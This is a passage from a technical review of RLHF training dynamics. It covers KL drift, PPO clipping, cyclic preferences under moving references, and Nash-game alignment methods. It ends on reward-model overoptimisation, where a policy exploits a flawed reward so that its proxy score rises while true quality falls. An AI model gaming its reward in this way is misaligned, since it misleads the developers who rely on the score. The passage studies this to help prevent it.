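The quadratic approximation works only while F stays roughly constant, and it fails quickly when there are few possible responses. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities for two responses, A and B, and every update moves it 0.01 nats towards A. After ten updates, A has a probability of about 99.7%. The formula gives a total drift of 1 nat, but the actual drift is 0.67 nats. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because A's probability can't exceed 100%.

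Total drift can grow much larger in long responses. In a response made of 1,000 independent two-way choices, each starting at fifty-fifty, a step of 0.01 nats for the whole response is only 0.00001 nats per choice. A hundred such steps in one direction move each choice to about 72%, for a total drift of about 97 nats, close to the predicted 100. The starting and final policies would rarely produce the same text, even though no single choice has changed dramatically.

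Real training combines both kinds of movement. Noise moves the policy in varying directions, while a consistent reward keeps moving it in the same direction. The consistent changes add up, as the rewards do in the exact solution for a moving reference. Lin and Zhang (2022) show the same in *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* for problems with many states, where each step changes the log-odds between two actions by the step size times the difference in their estimated values. The difference between a best action and a worse one doesn't shrink to zero, so with a constant step size, however small, the total change grows without limit.

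Noise alone could matter in a long training run. Ziegler and colleagues' style runs had about 1,950 policy updates. If each had been a random step of 0.01 nats, the total drift would have been about 20 nats, twice the larger of their two targets for divergence from the starting model.

### Does clipping limit the step?

PPO's clipping doesn't reliably enforce even the limit on each update. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk and found that the largest probability ratios between successive policies consistently exceeded the clipping limit, although the average KL divergence stayed low. Every ratio equals 1 when an iteration begins, so clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step, whose size depends on the optimiser. Once a ratio leaves the clipping range, clipping can remove its gradient, but it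 doesn't push the policy back, as *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out.

Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping. It scored 2,867 on a walking task, 2,371 on a hopping task and 831 on a humanoid task, while standard PPO scored 3,292, 2,513 and 806. Unclipped PPO did far better here than in the original comparison, where it scored −0.39, probably because Engstrom and colleagues tuned its learning rate and implementation details separately. Details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate affected the scores more than clipping did. Removing clipping therefore doesn't necessarily remove the limit on step size.

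In language models, the probability ratio can be a poor measure of how much an update changes the policy, because the vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens and most of them have very low probability. Qi and colleagues give two examples. Raising a token from 0.01% to 1% makes the ratio 100, so clipping blocks it, although the change is only about 0.01 nats. Lowering a token from 99% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.81, which the usual band allows, although the change is at least 0.18 nats. *BandPO* (2026) addresses this by making the width of the band depend on the token's probability.

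Qi and colleagues instead block updates according to an estimate of the divergence itself. They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect training score. Their method did, but methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates, as the sampling software and the training software computed increasingly different probabilities for the same tokens.

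Most of the damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a below-average response. Blocking only these updates was enough to stabilise training. The limit worked only when it measured distance from the probabilities used to generate the text. When it used probabilities recomputed by the training software, performance collapsed again.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces a KL limit on every token by projecting the new distribution back towards the old one when it exceeds the limit. The paper compares this with clipping on models of up to 14 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with GRPO, a PPO variant that scores each response against others to the same prompt, solved 64% of held-out problems with clipping and 69% with projection. With GSPO, a variant that computes ratios for whole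 responses, the model ended at 0% with clipping and 71% with projection. Both methods constrained about the same share of tokens, so the gain came from how they constrained them.

These experiments are good evidence that step limits can prevent sudden collapse. They are much weaker evidence about drift under a flawed reward, since most of the tasks had answers that software could check. Qi and colleagues ran two tests with a learned reward model, and their method scored higher than GRPO in both. But that same model supplied the training reward, so the higher scores don't rule out overoptimisation. Becker and colleagues state that their method limits distance from the previous policy, not from a fixed reference.

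### What each limit guarantees

If the algorithm actually enforces a step limit, the current batch stays informative about the updated policy, and a single update can do only limited harm. But over a hundred updates, the permitted losses and distances both add up, whereas the earlier limit of 1/β nats for a fixed reference holds after any number of updates.

But a fixed reference doesn't limit the size of each update. Suppose the reference chooses A and B equally often. A policy could alternate between choosing A 88% of the time and choosing B 88% of the time. It would always be 0.33 nats from the reference, but every update would move it 1.5 nats. Each batch would poorly represent the next policy's outputs, even though total drift stayed small.

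Classic RLHF combines PPO's clipping, which limits each update, with a KL penalty toward the starting model, which limits total drift. He et al. obtained their gains by penalizing both the size of each update and total drift. Some methods for preferences with no single best answer also use two penalties.

If the reward stays the same, a heavier penalty on distance from the current policy slows training without changing where it ends. For example, in the exact solution for a mixed reference, with a weight of 0.01 on distance from the starting model and 0.09 on distance from the current policy, the first round makes a tenth of the eventual change.

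## Why can training cycle or lose diversity when the reference follows the policy?

The exact solutions so far took each round's reward as given. But when a judge compares the policy's own responses, a response's chance of winning depends on what else the policy writes, so each update also changes the next round's reward. Chen and colleagues proved their results on oscillation and collapse by analysing this feedback.

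### A reward that depends on the policy

Chen and colleagues consider one prompt with K possible responses. P_ij is the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j, and these probabilities don't have to come from underlying scores. They train with IPO, which at its exact optimum maximises the policy's average win rate against sampled responses, minus the usual KL penalty. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes ordinary IPO as a best response to a fixed distribution of opponents. In the repeated version, the current policy writes a share λ of the opponents and a fixed source π_0 supplies the rest:

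μ_t(j) = λ·π_t(j) + (1 − λ)·π_0(j)

The win rate of response i is then w_t(i) = Σ_j P_ij·μ_t(j). With the mixed reference from earlier, which has weight α on the current policy, each round ends at

π_(t+1)(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α · π_ref(i)^(1−α) · exp(η·w_t(i))

If λ = 0, the win rates never change and the earlier formulas for a constant reward apply.

### Where cyclic preferences come from

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. It also finds that, under a standard model of random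 rankings with at least three labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

Language models can also produce cycles when they make repeated comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these cycles to a mixture of internally consistent orderings, from which a model may draw a different one for each comparison.

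### Rock, paper, scissors

Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability ½ + a, and let the original reference and the fixed source both be uniform. The uniform policy is then a resting point, because every response wins half its comparisons. To find out whether training returns there after a small disturbance, write the three probabilities as ⅓ + δ_A, ⅓ + δ_B and ⅓ + δ_C, where the δs sum to zero. A's win rate is ½ + aλ(δ_B − δ_C), and for small disturbances the update gives

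new δ_A = α·δ_A + (ηλa/3)·(δ_B − δ_C),

with matching equations for B and C. The term α·δ_A is the part of the disturbance that the reference retains. The other term moves probability towards whichever response beats the current favourite. Across the three responses, this movement is at a right angle to the disturbance and ηλa/√3 times as long. By Pythagoras's theorem, each round therefore multiplies the squared size of the disturbance by

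α² + a²η²λ²/3

If this number exceeds 1, the disturbance grows and the policy spirals away from uniform.

Suppose each response beats the next 80% of the time (a = 0.3) and all samples come from the current policy (λ = 1). With a fixed reference, training becomes unstable when β falls below about 0.17. When the reference follows the policy with α = 0.9, that threshold rises to about 0.40. At α = 1, training is unstable at every β.

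A fixed reference alone doesn't guarantee stability. With the reference fixed and β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 40% A, 30% B and 30% C puts 77% of its probability on A in round four, 86% on C in round five and 86% on B in round six.

The fixed reference does limit the size of these swings. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log-odds between two responses can't end up more than η/(1 − α) from the reference's log-odds. At α = 1 there is no such limit. When λ is also 1, the policy's KL distance from uniform, KL(uniform ‖ π_t), changes in each round by

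ln Σ π_t(i)·exp(η·[w_t(i) − ½])

The policy's average win rate against itself is ½, so this quantity is positive unless all the win rates are equal. The distance therefore grows every round, without limit, and the probability of at least one response gets arbitrarily close to zero. Cyclic preferences can therefore also make the policy lose diversity at any given moment, even though the most probable response keeps changing.

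Game theorists know the update with α = λ = 1 as Hedge, or multiplicative weights. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) recounts earlier proofs that it drives players in two-player zero-sum games towards extreme strategies and that they then fluctuate among them. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a similar result for a version with random updates. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou, 2023) explains that the average strategy over all rounds still comes close to an equilibrium, here the uniform policy, if η is small enough. But developers normally keep the last policy, not an average of all of them.

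A short training run might not show the cycle. With α = 1 and β = 1, a small disturbance grows by only 1.5% per round and takes about 37 rounds to complete a cycle. If β is lowered to 0.1, the disturbance doubles every round and completes a cycle in six rounds.

### DPO is more sensitive

Chen and colleagues derived a corresponding condition for DPO, which makes the uniform policy unstable when

α² + 16a²η²λ²/3 ≥ 1

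DPO is four times as sensitive to η because it converts win rates into Bradley–Terry scores. Near even odds, changing a win rate by 0.01 changes the score by 0.04. For a = 0.3 and λ = 1, the uniform policy is unstable when β is below the values in the table.

| Weight on the current policy (α) | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
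| 0.99 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 (replaced every round) | Unstable at any β | Unstable at any β |

At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, fully on-policy training with a fixed reference is unstable even when each response in a preference cycle beats the next only 55% of the time.

### When training must settle

For IPO, Chen and colleagues also proved that training converges to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences, if

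α + (ηλ/2)·‖P − ½‖ < 1

Here ‖P − ½‖ is the most that the matrix of preferences, with ½ subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector.

The proof shows that each round is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two policies closer together. It compares two runs that have identical settings but start from different policies, and tracks the gap between their log-probabilities. The reference carries a fraction α of this gap into the next round, and the sampled opponents add the rest of the new gap. A gap in log-probabilities produces a gap at most half as large in probabilities, and a share λ of that reaches the sampler. The preferences then multiply it by at most ‖P − ½‖, and the update multiplies it by η. The new gap is therefore at most α + ηλ‖P − ½‖/2 times the old one. If this factor is below 1, the gap shrinks every round until both runs reach the same policy. *When and How Human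 Curation Backfires* (2026) uses a similar argument for several models that train in a shared loop.

The condition is stricter than necessary. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it guarantees convergence for η below 3.8 with a fixed reference and below 0.38 at α = 0.9, but instability begins only at 5.8 and 2.5, respectively. The condition can also become useless when there are many responses, because ‖P − ½‖ can reach about K/π for K responses. With 1,000 responses and fully on-policy sampling, it would require β above about 160 in the worst case, even with a fixed reference.

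To avoid this dependence on K, let D measure the gap as the largest difference between the two runs in the log-odds of any pair of responses. Summed over all responses, the probabilities in the two runs then differ by at most D/2, so the difference between any two responses' win rates changes by at most λD/2. After one round, the gap is at most (α + ηλ/2)·D. Training therefore converges whenever α + ηλ/2 < 1, for any number of responses. With a fixed reference and fully on-policy IPO, any β above 0.5 is enough for convergence.

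### References that lag behind the policy

Chen and colleagues analyse a reference that mixes only the current policy and the starting model. At α = 1, the reference equals the policy at the start of each round, so it can't pull the policy back from a swing. A reference that is replaced every few hundred updates, or that is a running average of past policies, does provide some pull because it lags behind the current policy.

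*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared references in two-player games, including Connect Four and Othello. A periodically replaced reference and a running average were both far more robust than a fixed reference or none. But either could lag too far behind the player and pull it back to an outdated strategy that opponents could easily exploit. A reference replaced every 200 updates failed this way in 10 of 40 runs, while a running average with the same average lag failed in none. When their maximum lags were matched instead, the two failed about equally often.

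Changing the update rule can also prevent cycling, without using a reference. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for optimistic multiplicative weights, which extrapolates the latest change in the win rates instead of reacting only to their current values. The result for α = 1 therefore shows that replacing the reference every round can cause cycles under the plain update, but it doesn't show that every moving reference causes them.

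### Consistently ordered preferences

Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive when the responses have a ranking in which each does at least as well as those below it against every possible opponent. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this. Training then doesn't need to go in circles, but the better response in each pair gains an advantage in every round:

new log-odds = α·(old log-odds) + (1 − α)·(reference log-odds) + η·(gap in win rates)

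At α = 1, the gains accumulate forever, so the top response's probability tends to 1 and entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, falls to zero. If α is below 1, the gains level off at up to 1/(1 − α) times the gain from a single round, as they do for a constant reward.

Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and β = 0.1. A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's whatever the policy samples, so each round puts A's log-odds 1 above the reference's. With a fixed reference, A's probability stays at 73%. If the reference partly follows the policy, A's probability levels off at 88% for α = 0.5 and 99.995% for α = 0.9. If it follows the policy fully (α = 1), A's probability passes 99% after five rounds and keeps rising.

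For α below 1, Chen and colleagues give a lower bound on the eventual probability of the top response:

1 − 1/[exp(ηλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1]

Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap in win rates between neighbouring responses, measured against the fixed source. They conclude that concentration depends on ηλ/(1 − α), but their update multiplies the win rates by η alone, so the factor should be η/(1 − α). In the two-response example, A reaches 99.995% at α = 0.9 even if the policy supplies none of the samples. The bound also omits the reference's log-odds, so it can fail when the reference strongly favours worse responses. Their DPO version includes these log-odds.

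On-policy sampling can still increase concentration because it changes the gaps between responses' win rates. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and both almost always beat a long list of poor responses, A 99.8% of the time and B 99.3%. A's win rate is only about 0.004 higher than B's against the poor responses, but 0.23 higher against A and B themselves. If β = 0.1 and the reference gives A and B equal probability, one round of IPO gives A 51% of their combined probability when the comparisons are against the poor responses, and 91% when they are against A and B. As the policy improves, its samples shift from the poor responses towards A and B. Chen and colleagues prove that this effect occurs when a small group of good responses is much better than a long tail of other responses. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, DPO avoids the effect because its exact solution is the same for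 every sampler that gives all responses some probability.

### When concentration is a failure

If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, the goal is to put all the probability on it. The collapse theorem is less worrying in such cases, because the surviving response beats all the others. No other policy has a higher average win rate against any given set of opponents.

The same result is much less desirable when preferences reflect disagreement. In the 60–40 example, B wins 40% of comparisons, but at α = 0.9 the policy produces it only about once in 22,000 responses. If the people who prefer B are a consistent minority, they almost never get the answer they want. Many stories or pieces of advice may also be nearly as good as the favourite, but a user who asks for several would get the same one repeatedly.

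The policy can also concentrate too early. The theorem assumes that the win rate of every response is known, including responses the policy almost never writes. Real training uses only sampled responses, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that ordinary on-policy sampling can fail to discover rare high-quality ones. A policy that concentrates before finding them may never improve further. If the judge is biased, the policy may concentrate on a response that the judge overrates.

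Entropy may fall in a real run for reasons other than a moving reference, so the fall alone is not evidence against one. *STARE* (2026) derives a separate feedback loop in GRPO in which, under the paper's simplifying assumptions, a fall in entropy strengthens the pressure towards further falls.

### Simulations with HelpSteer

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions with HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. They kept only the 118 cyclic instances and the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They then ran the update formula on each instance for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy.

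In the cyclic instances, the average oscillation size increased with α and with ηλ. One example settled at low values of both but kept oscillating at α = 0.45 and ηλ = 8. In the ordered instances, raising α or η pushed the final entropy towards zero, as predicted. Raising λ increased entropy slightly, which contradicts the claim that ηλ/(1 − α) governs concentration. The main patterns also appeared with each preference estimated from only five simulated comparisons.

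The DPO simulations give weaker support for fixing the reference. Raising α destabilised one example, but across all 118 cyclic instances it barely changed the size of the oscillations, which depended mainly on η and λ. This may be because DPO becomes unstable easily. For a cycle in which neighbouring scores differ by one point, DPO oscillates at any α once ηλ exceeds about 1.9.

The cycles are partly a product of the method. A might beat B on helpfulness while B beats C on verbosity and C beats A on coherence, although each attribute alone gives a consistent order. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cyclic test sets from another dataset, UltraFeedback, in a similar way. Both constructions show that cycles can arise when judges change their criteria between comparisons, but neither measures how often people do this. Even with random criteria, only 1.6% of the HelpSteer instances were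 cyclic.

These simulations also didn't train a language model. They solved every round exactly for four responses whose probabilities could change independently. A real model has an enormous number of possible responses, shares parameters across prompts and usually goes through far fewer than 3,000 rounds. Its updates stop short of the exact solution, which can make training with a fixed reference more stable. If each round covers only half the distance to its target in log-odds, the instability threshold in the rock-paper-scissors example rises from η ≈ 5.8 to η = 10. When the reference is replaced every round, smaller updates slow the spiral but don't stop it.

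## How does a fixed reference help when preferences have no single best answer?

When preferences form a cycle, every response loses to some other, but training can still aim for a mix of responses that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Penalizing the policy for moving away from a fixed reference helps training settle, but usually on a slightly different mix. Several methods correct this by updating the reference, and they avoid cycling because they let the policy settle before each update.

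### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe alignment as a game. Two players each choose a policy, a judge compares their responses, and each player tries to maximise its win rate. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. A Nash policy π* satisfies

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ ½ for every policy π

Such a policy always exists, because both players have the same options and their win rates add up to 1.

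In one of their examples, three groups of people each care about only one comparison. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward without a penalty would give A every time. It would give B every time if the group that prefers B to A grew to just over a third of the population.

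The Nash policy is not always so varied. In the earlier 60–40 example, it always answers A.

### Why self-play circles the Nash policy

In ordinary self-play, the policy's opponent is its own current version, which is also the reference for the next update. One exact update changes the distance from the Nash policy as follows:

KL(π* ‖ π_new) = KL(π* ‖ π_old) − [P(π* ≻ π_old) − ½]/β + KL(π_old ‖ π_new)

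If the Nash policy gives every response some probability, it wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, so the term in square brackets is zero. The last term is positive whenever the policy changes, which produces the outward spiral seen in rock-paper-scissors. When updates are small, the last term is tiny and the policy almost follows a closed orbit.

The average of all the policies does converge. The standard analysis of multiplicative weights limits how far any fixed response can outperform the sequence of policies, and each policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself. A response's win rate against the average policy is the average of its win rates against the individual policies, so with K responses, a uniform start and a suitable β, no response beats the average of T policies with probability above ½ + √(ln K/(2T)). For three responses and 1,000 rounds, this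 bound is 52.3%.

To use this average, a developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each response. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) wrote in *COMAL* that they knew of no one who had done this with language models. Most work on preference games therefore aims for last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself settles.

### What the penalty changes

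Munos and colleagues subtract β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) from each player's payoff, with the same fixed reference for both. This makes the game strongly monotone, which guarantees a single equilibrium. To see why, let v_π(y) = P(y ≻ π) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the incentive to produce y more often when both players use π. For any two policies,

Σ [v_π(y) − v_π′(y)] · [π(y) − π′(y)] = −β · [KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π)]

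The win rates cancel from this sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Geometrically, the win rates push at a right angle to the line between the policies, while the penalty pulls inward along it. If both policies were equilibria, neither player could gain by moving from one toward the other, so the sum would be at least zero. But the right-hand side is negative unless the policies are identical, so there can be only one equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* points out that a game without the penalty can have infinitely many equilibria.

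An inward pull isn't enough if the updates are too large. That is why the policy could still swing between responses at β = 0.1 in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, even with a fixed reference. Three closely related methods add a second penalty, with weight κ, on distance from the current policy. Their exact update is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(w_t(y)/(β + κ)), where α = κ/(β + κ)

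and w_t(y) is the win rate of y against the current opponent. It has the same form as the IPO update with a mixed reference. In the earlier comparison, a larger α made training less stable because the total penalty stayed the same, which weakened the pull toward the fixed reference. Here, raising κ increases the total and leaves that pull at β. In the rock-paper-scissors game where each response beats the next 80% of the time, small disturbances at β = 0.1 die out once κ exceeds 0.1.

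### Nash-MD

The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Form the geometric mixture m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture, w_t(y) = P(y ≻ m_t), instead of its win rate against the current policy.
3. Take a mirror descent step from the mixture: π_(t+1)(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(w_t(y)/(β + κ)).

With π_β as the equilibrium of the penalised game, they prove that

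KL(π_β ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ α · KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + 2/(β + κ)²

Mixing in the reference produces the factor α. It also leaves KL terms, which combine with the win rates to give the penalised win rate of π_β against m_t. That win rate is at least ½ by the definition of an equilibrium, so the combined terms can't increase the distance. The remaining error shrinks as κ grows. Setting κ = βt/2 at step t gives a distance of at most 8/[β²(T + 1)] after T steps, a rate of O(1/T).

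A neural-network version was tested on summarising online posts. Every policy started from the same supervised model, which was also the fixed reference, and trained for 10,000 steps at β = 0.008. The runs differed in how much of the reference was mixed into the opponent. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries.

| Reference's share of the opponent | Win rate against self-play | Win rate against standard RLHF |
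|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 21.1% | 14.8% |

All these runs except standard RLHF had the same KL penalty, so the table shows the effect of changing the opponent, not of fixing the reference. Training against a fixed opponent, the supervised model, worked badly. The resulting policy beat that model 94.3% of the time but lost heavily to the others, which suggests that it had learned to exploit one opponent. Mixing a small share of the reference into the opponent seemed to help, though the dip at 25% is larger than the sampling error of about 2 points and may reflect variation between runs. Standard RLHF used a reward model instead of a preference model, and Munos and colleagues warn against using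 the comparison to judge which approach is better.

The convergence theorem doesn't explain these results. At β = 0.008, it guarantees only that an exact version would be within 12.5 nats of equilibrium after 10,000 steps.

### INPO and magnetic mirror descent

Sampling from a mixture of two language models is slow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), use the current policy as the opponent instead. They also avoid estimating win rates. For each pair of sampled responses, a squared loss pushes the winner's log-odds over the loser toward

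α · (log-odds under π_t) + (1 − α) · (log-odds under π_ref) + 1/[2(β + κ)]

The judge's choices vary, so the same pair can produce opposite targets. The exact update minimizes the loss averaged over these choices and over responses from the current policy. INPO also converges at a rate of O(1/T) if the policies' log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the reference's.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a preference model as the judge. INPO scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.5% and 29.6% for iterative DPO. In both benchmarks, a judge model compares answers with a baseline's.

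Very little of this gain came from the fixed reference. Without the penalty for moving away from it, INPO still scored 41.6% and 36.5%. Removing the penalty lowered the score in all six comparisons across three benchmarks and two kinds of judge, but by at most 2.2 percentage points on these two benchmarks. Three rounds may also be too few for cycling to appear.

Magnetic mirror descent comes from research on games. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* and tested it on games including versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. They call the reference a magnet. With a fixed magnet and exact updates, the method differs from INPO only in how the step size is labeled.

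Its convergence guarantee is stronger. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem and applies it to language models. If κ is at least L²/β, where L limits how quickly win rates respond to changes in the policy, the distance from π_β shrinks by a factor of at least α in every update. With L = 1, the distance is guaranteed to halve every 70 updates when β = 0.1, and every 6,900 or so when β = 0.01.

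### The price is a biased equilibrium

All three methods converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which generally differs from the Nash policy of the original game. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that an opponent can therefore always exploit the policy learned by magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet. An exception occurs when the reference is already a Nash policy, as with a uniform reference in symmetric rock-paper-scissors.

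A game from Liu and colleagues shows the bias. B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The reference strongly favours B. The table gives the exact equilibrium for several penalties and the best response to each.

| Policy | A | B | C | Best reply and its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | C, 64.0% |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.5 | 18.2% | 43.2% | 38.7% | C, 61.8% |
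| Equilibrium at β = 0.1 | 27.5% | 28.0% | 44.5% | C, 52.9% |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.01 | 35.6% | 26.9% | 37.5% | A, 50.5% |
| Nash policy | 36.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% | Any, 50.0% |

At β = 0.1, C has a higher probability than under either the reference or the Nash policy, so the bias isn't a simple compromise between the two. This happens because the penalty for producing B is small and C beats B.

A smaller β reduces the bias but weakens the inward pull, which makes the guaranteed convergence much slower. Liu and colleagues treat the bias as a failure because the policy no longer wins at least half its comparisons against every rival. Munos and colleagues accept the bias because a preference model, like a reward model, may be less accurate far from the reference policy.

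### Solve the game, then move the reference

The bias disappears if training solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. Both COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization do this. In the example at β = 0.1, the distance from the Nash policy to the reference, KL(π* ‖ π_ref), starts at 0.122 nats and falls to 0.021, 0.004 and 0.0008 nats after the first, second and third rounds. The policy is then 38.0% A, 25.8% B and 36.2% C, and the best reply to it wins only 50.7% of the time.

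Ordinary self-play also moves the reference to the latest policy, but it updates against the old policy's responses. A solved game satisfies π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_new)/β), so the win rates are those against the new policy. This changes the sign of the last term in the distance formula:

KL(π* ‖ π_new) = KL(π* ‖ π_old) − [P(π* ≻ π_new) − ½]/β − KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

The term in square brackets can't be negative, so every move that changes the policy brings it closer to π*. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors game at β = 0.1, replacing the reference after every exact update doubles a small disturbance, whereas solving the game before each replacement halves it.

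The solution doesn't have to be exact. When training on that game uses β = 0.1 and κ = 0.4, a small disturbance grows by 6% to 8% between reference moves if the reference moves after one, two or three updates. With four updates between moves it barely changes, with five it shrinks by 9%, and with ten it shrinks by 65%. Wang and colleagues state that training converges when the reference moves after a fixed number of updates, but that number has to be large enough. If it is one, their method becomes ordinary self-play.

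Liu and colleagues also prove convergence for approximate solutions, as long as the errors shrink quickly. The accuracy they require is impractical, at about 10⁻²⁴ nats for the first move in the three-response game. They also assume that some Nash policy uses every response the starting model can produce. This assumption can fail for a language model, which can produce nonsense that loses to everything else and that no Nash policy would use. The distance formula for exact solutions doesn't need this assumption.

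These proofs cover games in which each player makes one choice. *NashDreamer*, which studies games with hidden information and many moves, says there appear to be no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet.

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) use repeated solutions for a different purpose, to make each game easier to solve. They keep the penalty for moving away from the original reference and add a second for moving away from the previous solution. The method therefore converges to the biased equilibrium π_β, which is their goal because they want the model to stay close to the original reference. Their guarantee for self-play with neural networks requires β to be above a threshold unless the second penalty is added. In practice, they replace the previous solution with a running average of the policy's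 parameters.

### Results

In the three-response game, Liu and colleagues found that iterative DPO and IPO cycled, while INPO settled on a policy other than the Nash policy. COMAL, which moved its reference policy after every 25 updates, reached the Nash policy.

They then trained Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, for up to 42 rounds. COMAL trained the model the same way as INPO for 12 rounds, then moved the reference. It kept improving until the sixth of seven passes through the prompts, while INPO began to decline after the fifth. COMAL's best version beat the best INPO models 51.3% and 55.2% of the time, though 51.3% is too close to even to mean much. When Liu and colleagues moved the reference, they also increased the penalty on each update, so the reference may not explain the whole difference. The same model acted as judge in training and evaluation.

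Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts. After three rounds with a moving reference, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers in 79.5% of comparisons and the original supervised model's in 9.6%. Keeping the original reference throughout gave clearly worse results. This fits the theory, but moving the reference also loosens the limit on total drift, so a fixed reference with a smaller β might have closed part of the gap.

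Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In comparisons scored by a separate judge model, their method beat online IPO 56% of the time and online DPO 53% of the time. Online IPO already had a penalty toward the fixed reference, so the main difference was the added penalty toward the running average. They left out Nash-MD because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

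None of these experiments measured how cyclic the judge's preferences were, which can affect how much repeated rounds help. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) study a version of the penalised game with a fixed reference in which each round finds the best reply to the previous policy. When preferences almost fit a single ranking by score, the first round nearly matches ordinary reward-based training, the second makes most of the correction for cycles, and further rounds change little. On data with as few cycles as HelpSteer, solving the game might therefore improve little on reward-based training.

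## Does a fixed reference stop a policy from exploiting a flawed reward?

A policy exploits a flawed reward when its score rises while its responses get worse. A fixed reference can limit this by keeping the policy close to the starting model. In several experiments, however, it worked no better than stopping training early, and in principle a policy can exploit some kinds of reward error while staying very close to the reference. Retraining the reward model can correct its errors, but only if the policy hasn't already collapsed.

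### The argument for an anchor

The argument for anchoring a policy to the starting model is that a reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. Training then makes the error matter more by moving the policy towards responses the reward model overrates.

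Strictly, this argument supports staying near the policy that generated the compared responses. In round one, that policy is the starting model. But if later rounds collect new comparisons, the region where the reward model is accurate shifts, while a fixed reference stays at the starting model.

### Rise and fall

Measuring this effect in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the gold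 score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

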